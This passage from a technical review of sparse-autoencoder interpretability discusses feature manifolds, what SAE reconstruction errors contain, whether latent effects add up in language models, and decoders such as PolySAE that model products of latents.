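where dᵢ is a dictionary vector of length 1 and fᵢ is the latent's strength. The squared length of a reconstruction includes twice this quantity for every pair of latents. Two neighbouring arrows of the pentagon described earlier, for example, overlap by 0.31. Each has a squared length of 1, but their sum has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.31 = 2.62. The squared lengths have an interaction contrast of 0.62 even though the vectors simply add.

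### Curved features and the supply of latents

An SAE can reconstruct a circle without error. A circle lies in a plane, so four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on it if two can be active at once. But the sparsity penalty favours a different solution. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the latents divided it into short arcs, with each latent active on one arc. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens.

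A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as this circle. If adding latents to a common manifold keeps lowering the loss, an SAE may do that instead of learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a manifold to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows in proportion to

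N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, making a dictionary ten times as large increases the number of features it discovers by a factor of only about 5.4. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents were used to represent that manifold.

An SAE that uses many of its latents for common curves has fewer left for the rare combinations that outer products create, which could indirectly affect configural information. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows how common the features are or what shapes they have. When their artificial manifolds also varied in distance from the origin, extra latents soon stopped helping.

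Tiling also makes a dictionary harder to read, even when it reconstructs the manifold well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling, a local solution, from a global one, in which a small group of latents spans the whole manifold. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B mostly found redundant tiling. Most of the dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for decades and others for final digits. A researcher who looked at these latents one at a time would not see that the years form a curve, so Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for groups of latents.

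### Do the errors do unusual damage?

Researchers can also judge what the error contains by removing it. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. For comparison, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random changes did. This suggested that SAEs systematically leave out something the predictions depend on, and joint effects were one candidate.

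The result depends on how the random directions are chosen. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction chosen without regard to this will mostly disturb the model in ways that matter little. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that GPT-2 was much more sensitive to random directions when they had the same mean and covariance as real activations.

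Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected a flaw in Heimersheim and Mendel's baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations. On about two million tokens, they confirmed Gurnee's result with his baseline, but with their own baseline the SAE errors were generally about as disruptive as random changes of the same size. The comparison varied considerably from layer to layer.

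The better baseline removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations adds some real features and removes others. An error that does as much damage as such a difference could well consist of real features, including conjunctions. The averages would also hide a joint effect that mattered on only a few tokens.

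Evidence from a single task suggests that the errors contain useful information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes preliminary experiments on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". When the researchers replaced the SAE errors with those from a sentence that required the other verb form, Gemma 2 2B shifted towards that form. The information the errors carried may have been an ordinary feature for singular or plural that the dictionary had missed.

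Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked these plateaus. Making the latents' statistics and geometry more realistic brought the artificial activations closer to real ones, but they still had no plateaus. A real activation is therefore more than an arbitrary collection of latents. The difference could lie in how the latents combine or in something in the error that no latent represents.

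### Low error without an explanation

A low reported error can itself be misleading. In many language models, a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction, and an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that if this direction holds a share s of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

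error on everything else ≈ reported error / (1 − s).

Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested.

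Even a small reconstruction error can have a large effect on a model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped part of a model's representation of one concept for the corresponding part of another. That part held about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest of the representation instead.

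An SAE can also bring the error to zero by learning a conjunction latent, as in the worked example, but the latent doesn't show how the network computed the combination. A lower training loss also doesn't mean that the latents match the network's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a case in which the data came from two features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

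Some joint effects leave no error even without a latent for the pair. Suppose the capybara's presence doubles the strength of the duck's direction:

x = (a + ab)·u + b·v

The activations have an interaction contrast of u, so the network has computed a joint effect. But the "duck" latent can take the value 2 when the capybara is present and 1 when it is not, which makes the reconstruction perfect. A value of 2 could also mean that the duck is large or close to the camera. To tell whether the capybara is responsible, a researcher would have to remove it and see whether the latent fell to 1.

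## Whether the effects of features add up

An SAE's decoder adds up the contributions of its latents, but their effects on the model's answer need not add up, because the activation first passes through later layers that aren't linear. If removing one latent weakens the model's preference for the right answer by 2 and removing another weakens it by 3, removing both won't necessarily weaken it by 5. Suppose latents A and B each contribute 1 to the input of a unit in a later MLP layer, and the unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or 0 if it doesn't. With both latents the output is 0.5, and with one or neither it is 0. Removing either latent lowers the output by 0.5, and removing both also lowers it by 0.5, although the separate effects sum to 1.

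### Removing latents in combination

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used the same procedure on every prompt to measure how far the combined effect of latents departs from the sum of their individual effects.

1. They recorded the activation x at one layer and one token, and selected the 16 latents that were most active there.
2. They chose a random subset S of the 16, with each latent having an even chance of staying, and subtracted the contributions of the rest:

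   x(S) = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the selected latents that are not in S.

Everything else in the activation stayed fixed, including the reconstruction error. They then ran the rest of the model from x(S) and recorded one number, such as the logit (the raw score) of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. They did this for 384 subsets. They fitted an additive formula, with a constant and one effect for each latent, to 256 of the subsets and used it to predict the response to the other 128.

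To measure non-additivity, they divided the average squared error of these predictions by the variance of the responses. We can call this the additivity residual. It is zero if the effects add up. A second formula also had a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents.

The main experiments used the language models Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, with 1,000 prompts for each model and task. As a check, Ma and colleagues replaced the model's output with a linear function of the activation, so the effects had to add up. The residual was then zero to twelve decimal places.

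### A four-cell example

Two latents have only four subsets. The responses in this table are invented. The last column shows the matching condition in the complete version of the composite face test, where a trial is congruent if both halves of the face have the same correct answer.

| Latents kept | Response (invented) | Matching condition with faces |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | Incongruent, misaligned |
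| A | 2 | Congruent, misaligned |
| B | 3 | Incongruent, aligned |
| A and B | 6 | Congruent, aligned |

Latent A adds 1 when B is absent and 3 when B is present, so the interaction contrast is 2. The face test measures the same kind of interaction, in which congruency has a larger effect when the face halves are aligned. In Shyi and Wang's experiment, congruency raised d′ by 1.21 when the halves were aligned and by 0.27 when they were misaligned, a contrast of 0.94.

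The best additive formula predicts 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5 for the four cells, each off by 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the responses is 3.5, so the additivity residual is 0.25/3.5, or about 7 per cent. That seems small, given that B triples the effect of A.

### How large the interactions were

The median residuals, in per cent, were in the same range as in the invented example or below it.

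| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Verb agreement | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

An additive formula therefore explains at least 90 per cent of the variance in every row, which makes it useful for roughly predicting the effect of removing several latents together. It is weaker evidence that latents act independently, because squaring makes moderate interactions look tiny. Suppose that each of the 16 latents has an average effect of 1, and that they interact only in eight separate pairs. A residual of 5 per cent then implies a contrast of 0.65 in every pair, so each latent's effect nearly doubles, from about 0.68 to 1.32, when its partner is present.

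Adding terms for pairs of latents removed between 60 and 90 per cent of the additive formula's residual in most settings, but only 28 per cent for number comparison in Gemma. The remainder overestimates the effects of interactions among three or more latents, because it includes the error from estimating 137 numbers from 256 subsets. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, the formula ranked new subsets less accurately in all 18 settings, so the pair terms didn't help merely by making the formula more flexible. Ma and colleagues fitted the pair terms to the model's responses, whereas *PolySAE* (2026) builds interaction terms into the decoder.

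The residual was smaller at the latest layer tested than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, for instance, it fell from 17.7 to 2.0 per cent. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 20.0 to 25.6 per cent. Part of the decline probably occurs because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer.

Across six SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the size of the reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the additive formula got the direction of a change wrong. The additivity residual correlated more strongly (0.27 to 0.43), but this is partly because both measures come from the errors of the same formula.

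Ma and colleagues also tested whether latents are better units than other ways of dividing up the same activation. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same directions. The mixtures had a higher residual in all 18 settings. The difference was sometimes large (12.0 against 2.2 per cent for verb agreement in Mistral) and sometimes very small (6.6 against 6.5 per cent for number comparison in the same model).

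Random mixtures are a low bar, though. Three contributions p, q and r have the same sum as these mixtures:

(2q + 2r − p)/3, (2p + 2r − q)/3 and (2p + 2q − r)/3.

Suppose that the response is the square of p's strength and ignores q and r. The effects of the latents then add perfectly, because p is either present or absent. But keeping only the second mixture gives (2/3)² = 4/9, keeping only the third also gives 4/9, and keeping both gives (4/3)² = 16/9. The two mixtures therefore have a contrast of 8/9, even though the response depends on only one latent. The comparison shows that SAE latents do better than arbitrary units, but not that they match the network's own features.

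### Conjunctions in removal experiments

The sign of an interaction is easy to misread when the data come from removals, because a positive interaction contrast makes the joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses. In the invented example, removing A from the full set lowers the response from 6 to 3, removing B lowers it to 2, and removing both lowers it to 1. The separate losses are 3 and 4, which sum to 7, but the joint loss is only 5. In the extreme case, a unit needs both latents, so removing either one silences it and removing the other causes no further loss.

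In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed SAE latents from Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of cells. Removing two latents together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing them separately, and for three latents the ratio was 0.59. Of 5,000 effects on later latents, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum and only 0.14 per cent were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the latents are redundant and that the model has no logic gates requiring several of them at once. But such gates would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum. If two latents were exact duplicates and either was enough, the joint effect would be larger than the sum, because removing only one would have no effect. To tell what the latents compute, one would need to measure the response to each subset, not only the ratio.

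A low residual is also compatible with configural computation earlier in the network, because the residual measures only how much the later layers combine features. If the dictionary in the duck and capybara example has no latent for the joint effect w, then w is part of the reconstruction error, which Ma and colleagues' procedure leaves in place in every subset. A later layer that used only w would respond identically with or without the "duck" and "capybara" latents, so the contrast would be zero. If the dictionary does have a latent for w, that latent has its own effect, which can add to the others.

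### The choice of scale

Two effects can add on one scale and interact on another. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and latents A and B each add 2 to z, the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The probability that the model chooses the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Latents kept | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −4.018 | 0.018 |
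| A | −2 | −2.127 | 0.119 |
| B | −2 | −2.127 | 0.119 |
| A and B | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −0.457 | +0.280 |

The latents add on the first scale, look redundant on the second and reinforce each other on the third. The prompt also affects the contrast in probabilities. If the logit difference starts at 0 instead of −4, the probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and their contrast is −0.280. A researcher who used probabilities could report synergy on hard prompts and redundancy on easy ones even if the mechanism is the same.

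Ma and colleagues used logits for the six main tasks, which avoids this problem. However, they scored fact recall by the logit of a single word and the other five tasks by the difference between two logits. Fact recall had a higher residual than copying and verb agreement in all three models, and the different scoring could account for some of that gap.

Even for a single latent, the effects of removing two parts of its contribution can fail to add up to the effect of removing the whole. Delisle and Tan split each latent's contribution into the part along a model's dominant direction and the rest, then removed each part separately. For the 50 most important latents in Pythia-6.9B, the resulting increases in loss totaled 2.23, compared with 1.99 when they removed each latent's whole contribution, one latent at a time. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, which Delisle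 and Tan point out is not a linear scale.

Accuracy is an even harsher test of additivity, because an answer counts as wrong until its logit exceeds all the others. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B in 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additivity residual was 64 per cent, and pair terms reduced it only to 39 per cent. In five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics, the formula with pair terms predicted new combinations worse than the additive formula did. Besides the use of accuracy, another possible reason is that they added each direction to a different layer, so the later directions acted on activations that the earlier ones had already changed.

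### Activations outside the normal range

On average, the procedure deletes eight of the 16 strongest latents at a single token. The resulting activation may be unlike any that occurred in training, so the model's response could reflect how it fails on unfamiliar activations more than how it normally works. This is a serious concern because Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. If removing one latent leaves the activation on the plateau and removing several pushes it off, the latents will appear to interact regardless of what they represent.

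Keeping the rest of the activation fixed limits the damage from removing latents, and Ma and colleagues also tried milder interventions in nine of the settings. When they kept each latent with 75 per cent probability, pair terms still improved the ranking of subsets in all nine. When they subtracted only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of the nine.

The second result doesn't settle whether damage caused the interactions, because any smooth function is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Halving the contributions roughly halves each single effect and quarters each pair's contrast. Since the residual compares the squares of these quantities, it should fall to about a quarter of its value even if every activation is normal. A better test would replace a latent's strength with its strength on a similar prompt, so that the altered activations stay closer to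 those the model normally produces.

### How many interactions there are

Each additional latent doubles the number of subsets. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, of which Ma and colleagues sampled 384. If 300 latents are active at once, as is roughly the case in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, they form 44,850 pairs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Testing every subset is infeasible, as AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) stresses, so any practical test relies on most interactions being negligible.

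The best evidence comes from experiments that remove pieces of the input instead of latents. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masked sets of words or sentences to find the combinations that most influenced a model's output. It used techniques from error-correcting codes to choose masks so that each strong combination would leave a recognisable pattern of changes in the output, which avoided having to try every combination. The table shows the share of variance that different formulas explained on new masks.

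| Input | Single effects | With pairs | With triples | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 209 |
| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 108 |
| Questions on a paragraph, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | Not run | 0.58 | 77 |

Most of the terms involved fewer than five words or sentences. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" matter as a pair. Some influential combinations were larger than pairs. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is rolling away from the people on the track. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". The model may have been responding to the familiar puzzle as a whole, as in template matching.

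For reviews of over 1,000 words, SPEX used an average of only 82 terms, which explained 71 per cent of the variance. The remaining 29 per cent could still include the effects of thousands of weak interactions, because SPEX searches for a few strong ones.

Single effects explain far less here than they did for SAE latents in late layers. One plausible reason is that the early and middle layers do much of the combining, so by a late layer the results are separate directions whose effects nearly add. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and scales differ, but the additivity residual also declines with depth, which supports this explanation.

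Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also found, in *ProxySPEX*, that if several words form one of the strongest interactions, dropping any one of them leaves another of the strongest interactions more than 80 per cent of the time. Their method uses this pattern and needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. They acknowledge that it does worse when an interaction has no such smaller ones within it. Checking whether two identifiers match is an interaction of this type, because neither identifier has any effect by itself. The method could therefore miss some of the binding that configural computation needs.

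When Butler and colleagues removed attention heads from Llama-3.1 8B instead of removing words from its input, interactions made up a larger share of the effects in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. SAE latents usually show the opposite trend. The difference could be because they measured accuracy on history questions or because they removed whole heads.

Another line of research describes a model's output as a sum of AND terms, which contribute only if all their inputs are present, and OR terms, which contribute if at least one is. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) divided inputs to language and image models into ten pieces, which allows 2,048 terms. Only about 10 to 79 terms had a sizeable effect, depending on the model, and the strongest 100 explained 99.7 per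 cent of the variance in the output across all 1,024 masked versions of the input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of terms closely match the model's output, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports similar sparsity in eleven language models.

These figures make the models look somewhat simpler than they are. With 2,048 adjustable terms for 1,024 outputs, many different sets of terms fit perfectly, so it is possible to choose a sparse one. However, interactions among few inputs do seem more dependable. Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of a model on the test data and checked which interactions both copies shared. The copies shared more than 70 per cent of the effect of single inputs, but only 33 per cent of the effect of interactions among six inputs.

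### When the answer depends on an interaction

Interactions between features can determine a model's answer even when they are sparse or small. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that an event runs from January to March and asked when an equally long event starting in May would end. The answer, July, depends on all three months, and adding up a separate contribution from each month cannot give the right answer for every combination.

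They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months and divided the activation at the last token into an average, a term for each month, a term for each pair and a term for the triple. The pair term for the first two months A and B is

h_AB = (average of x over the third month) − μ − h_A − h_B,

where μ is the overall average and h_A and h_B are the single terms. This extends the interaction contrast from two values of each input to twelve.

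In Llama-3.1 8B, the correct month was among the top three predictions 85 per cent of the time. Removing the pair term for the first two months at layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced this figure. From about layer 18, the critical term was the triple term, which was arranged by answer. Keeping only the average and the triple term at those layers made the model more accurate than it was without intervention.

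The other two pair terms were also neatly arranged by the difference between their months, but removing them had little effect. Control prompts suggested that such order can arise just because the months occur together. A researcher who finds a clean interaction in a model's activations, or a latent that matches it, would still have to remove it to learn whether the model uses it.

Arora and colleagues replaced the useful pair term with the corresponding term from prompts about hours of the day, and the model could still compute the month. A template would fail this test, so the term represents an interval in a form that works for new material, as a relation should.

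They studied the activations without an SAE. The same division would also work on an SAE's reconstructions, and comparing the reconstructions with the original activations at layers 15 and 18 would show whether a dictionary keeps the interval and the answer or only the individual months. The number of combinations is again an obstacle, since a fourth month would raise the number of prompts from 1,728 to 20,736.

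## Dictionaries with terms for feature combinations

An ordinary SAE either learns a latent for a joint effect or leaves the effect in the reconstruction error. Some newer dictionaries can instead represent the effect by multiplying features as well as adding them. A product of the "duck" and "capybara" latents could supply the direction w that appears only when both animals are present, and would show which two features w depends on.

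The more ways a decoder can combine latents, the more sets of latents can account for the same activations, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network itself combines the features those latents represent. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) attributes the linear assumption behind SAEs to a gap in the theory of sparse dictionary learning, which does not guarantee that training can identify features that combine nonlinearly.

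### How PolySAE multiplies latents

The fullest attempt so far is *PolySAE*, which Koromilas, Demou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its encoder is that of an ordinary SAE and computes a strength fᵢ for each latent, with about 64 latents active on each token. The decoder is different:

x̂ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ fᵢfⱼfₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first two terms are the ordinary decoder. The third adds a vector bᵢⱼ for every pair of active latents, scaled by the product of their strengths, and the fourth does the same for triples. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, which control how much the products contribute overall. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

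Koromilas and colleagues use the example of "Starbucks". A decoder that only adds can turn "star" and "coffee" into a mixture of stars and coffee. With a product term, the pair can contribute a further direction, such as one for brands. What "star" adds to the reconstruction then depends on whether "coffee" is active. Writing s for "star" and c for "coffee", and leaving out triples, its contribution is

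fₛdₛ + λ₂fₛ²bₛₛ + 2λ₂fₛf꜀bₛ꜀.

The last part is the interaction contrast of the two latents, and it vanishes when "coffee" is off.

Storing a separate vector for every pair is out of the question. For GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has 16,384 latents, which form 134 million pairs, and each vector has 768 numbers, so the pairs alone would need about 103 billion. PolySAE instead gives each latent 64 weights uᵢᵣ. On each token it computes 64 weighted sums of the latents' strengths, squares them, and uses the squares to scale 64 output vectors cᵣ:

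pᵣ = Σᵢ uᵢᵣfᵢ, and the pair term is λ₂ Σᵣ pᵣ²cᵣ

The term for triples uses cubes and a second set of 64 output vectors. This low-rank factorisation replaces a huge table of independent entries with a few shared components.

Squares of sums can produce products, because (s + c)² contains 2sc. Two sums are enough to isolate the product, one that adds the latents and one that subtracts them:

| Active latents | (s + c)² | (s − c)² | A quarter of the difference |
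|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Star" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Coffee" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals s × c. In the same way, PolySAE could perfectly reconstruct all four activations in the duck and capybara example with only a "duck" latent and a "capybara" latent.

PolySAE's product term cannot by itself distinguish the composition "Starbucks" from the mere co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee", a limitation that Koromilas and colleagues attribute to linear decoders. PolySAE's decoder receives the same code as a linear decoder would. If both latents are as active on a token about a film star's coffee as they are on "Starbucks", their product is the same, and the decoder adds the same brand direction. Any difference between the two cases would have to come from the encoder.

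The product is also the same in either order, so it can show that two features occur together but not how they are related. For example, "duck" times "capybara" has the same value whichever animal is on top. Koromilas and colleagues cite Smolensky's tensor products as a model, but those would bind each animal to a role, and PolySAE has no roles.

PolySAE adds 688,130 parameters to the roughly 25.18 million in an SAE of this size for GPT-2 Small, an increase of 2.7 per cent. The additions are 768² = 589,824 parameters for a matrix in its factorised linear decoder, 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 for the output vectors, and the two scale factors. The same number of parameters would be enough for about 450 more ordinary latents. Training took 20 per cent longer. The increase is small because all 134 million pairs share the same 64 output vectors, and each latent has only 64 weights to determine how it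 interacts with every other latent.

### Reconstruction and probing results

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three designs: top-k, BatchTopK (which limits the active latents per batch instead of per token) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones). They tested the latents on six classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For each class, they picked the latent whose average activity differed most between members and non-members, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is out of 100 here and combines the share of members a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

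The table shows the top-k results. The five-latent scores come from adding the reported gain for using five latents to the one-latent score.

| Model | Error, SAE | Error, PolySAE | F1 with one latent, SAE | F1 with one latent, PolySAE | F1 with five, SAE | F1 with five, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
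| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

If activations contained many joint effects that a linear decoder misses, the product terms should have reduced the reconstruction error. In the 12 comparisons, the error rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three, all three of them Matryoshka. The terms therefore recovered little or no variance that the linear decoder had missed.

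This doesn't show that there was nothing to recover. An ordinary SAE is a PolySAE with λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero, so the best PolySAE should fit at least as well as the best SAE. The PolySAE's error of 0.55, against 0.52 for the SAE, suggests training didn't find the best solution. Using more than 64 sums didn't reduce the error. Koromilas and colleagues infer that 64 are enough to capture the interactions, but the result would be the same if the products explained very little with any number of sums.

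The F1 scores are more encouraging. With one latent, PolySAE scored higher in every comparison, by an average of 8.3 points. But the classifiers receive only the latents' strengths, which the linear encoder computes, and not the products. So the result is evidence that training with a different decoder leads to better latents. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, so that each latent can track one property more cleanly. That would help anyone who interprets latents one at a time, even if the products didn't match anything the network does.

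Part of the advantage comes from how the information is spread over the latents. With five latents, the average lead shrinks to 5.5 points, and on Gemma the ordinary top-k SAE is 7 points ahead.

It also isn't clear that the products are responsible for the better latents. PolySAE builds its linear dictionary from the same weights uᵢᵣ as the products, and requires the 768 columns to be perpendicular to one another. On GPT-2 Small, dropping this requirement lowered F1 from 77.9 to 75.0, so details of the factorisation matter. The most useful control would keep this decoder and switch the products off. It would be easy to run, but Koromilas and colleagues didn't test it.

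A second reported measure is the distance between a latent's distribution of activity on members of a class and its distribution on non-members. This distance was usually two to ten times as large for PolySAE, but it grows with the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation would double the distance without making the classes any easier to tell apart.

### Do the products capture composition?

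Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the products reflect more than co-occurrence by measuring the length of each pair's vector, λ₂bᵢⱼ, in GPT-2 Small. This length had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together. An ordinary SAE has no pair vectors, so they used the covariance of the two latents' activity instead, which had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

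The two correlations involve different kinds of quantity. A pair vector's length depends only on the trained weights, while covariance is calculated from the same activity as the co-occurrence counts, so it is bound to resemble them. Suppose two latents are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, always with strength 1, and are active together on 0.5 per cent. Their covariance is 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0049, almost exactly their rate of co-occurrence. The covariance of PolySAE's own latents would probably also correlate strongly with co-occurrence.

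The correlation of 0.06 shows that the pair vectors aren't a copy of the co-occurrence counts, but random vectors would also have a correlation near zero. The factorisation makes a low correlation likely, because two latents with large weights in the same sums have a long pair vector whether or not they ever occur together.

Koromilas and colleagues then checked whether the pairs make sense. The examples they selected include "secret" with "WikiLeaks", on the title "WikiSecrets", and "business" with "man", on "businessman". Among the 10,000 most active latents, 292,361 pairs had a vector of non-negligible length. They evaluated 70,000 of these pairs by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini the words that most activated each latent and sentences in which both latents were active. The model rated from 0 to 1 how well the sentences matched the concept that the two latents implied, and 8,550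 pairs, or 12 per cent, scored above 0.9.

Thousands of pairs thus have contexts that fit both latents. But GPT-4o-mini received only sentences in which both were active, not what the product added to the reconstruction, so a pair that merely co-occurred could also have scored well. Rating pairs with very short vectors would show how many high scores to expect by chance.

The "Starbucks" example is open to doubt. In a sentence about beer with espresso, PolySAE's "star" and "coffee" latents were both active on the name, while the ordinary SAE had a latent for "Apple" and "Google". Koromilas and colleagues count this as a failure of the ordinary SAE, but a latent for well-known companies describes Starbucks rather well. The company has nothing to do with stars, so PolySAE's "star" latent may be responding only to the spelling.

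### Steering with two directions

In the last experiment, Koromilas and colleagues tried to steer GPT-2 Small towards 27 composite concepts, using 12 prompts for each. They added the dictionary vectors of two latents to the residual stream at every token:

x′ = x + α(dᵢ + dⱼ)

They then measured how high the target word ranked among the model's predictions. With PolySAE's vectors, the rank improved in 230 of 324 cases and got worse in 3. PolySAE's average result was better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. In one case, they steered with "Canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline. PolySAE's vectors led to "Keystone XL", and the ordinary SAE's led to "Trans Mountain pipeline".

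The steering vector is a sum with no product terms, so the experiment tests only PolySAE's linear dictionary. Like the F1 scores, it supports the conclusion that PolySAE's individual latents are better. The comparison somewhat favors PolySAE, since Koromilas and colleagues took the concepts from their examples of its interactions. Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so the ordinary vectors had combined "Canada" and "oil" too and missed only the chosen word.

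One could test the products by adding the pair vector bᵢⱼ alone and checking whether it produces the composite concept. One could also subtract the pair's product from an activation while leaving both latents in place, a variation on the subset removals of Ma and colleagues. If the output didn't change, later layers would not be using the product, even if the pair looked sensible.

### Predicting the error from pairs of latents

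Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, uses a separate component for interactions. Claflin's hypothesis is that networks store how features combine alongside the features themselves. "Surprise" with "birthday" produces joy, for instance, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" produces anxiety. The component takes the SAE's code and predicts the reconstruction error from it. It has a linear part and a part for pairs, which in its standard form is

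½[(Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢfᵢ)²],

where vᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers for latent i, and the squares apply to each number separately. Subtracting the second sum removes every latent's product with itself and leaves only products of different latents. PolySAE keeps the self-products, so its quadratic term can also change how a single latent's contribution grows with its strength.

Claflin trained this on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, with an SAE of 50,000 latents. The component reduced the error by 23 per cent, from 0.367 to 0.281. That looks like the improvement PolySAE failed to produce, but 95.5 per cent of the correction came from the linear part. A linear part can't represent an interaction. It doesn't even add anything to what an SAE can express, because the decoder is already a linear function of the code. If the decoder is D and the linear part is W, then

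Df + Wf = (D + W)f,

so a single, better-fitted decoder would do the same job. The result mostly shows that the original decoder was a poor fit for the code. In this comparison Claflin kept only the 250 strongest latents, which probably contributed to the poor fit.

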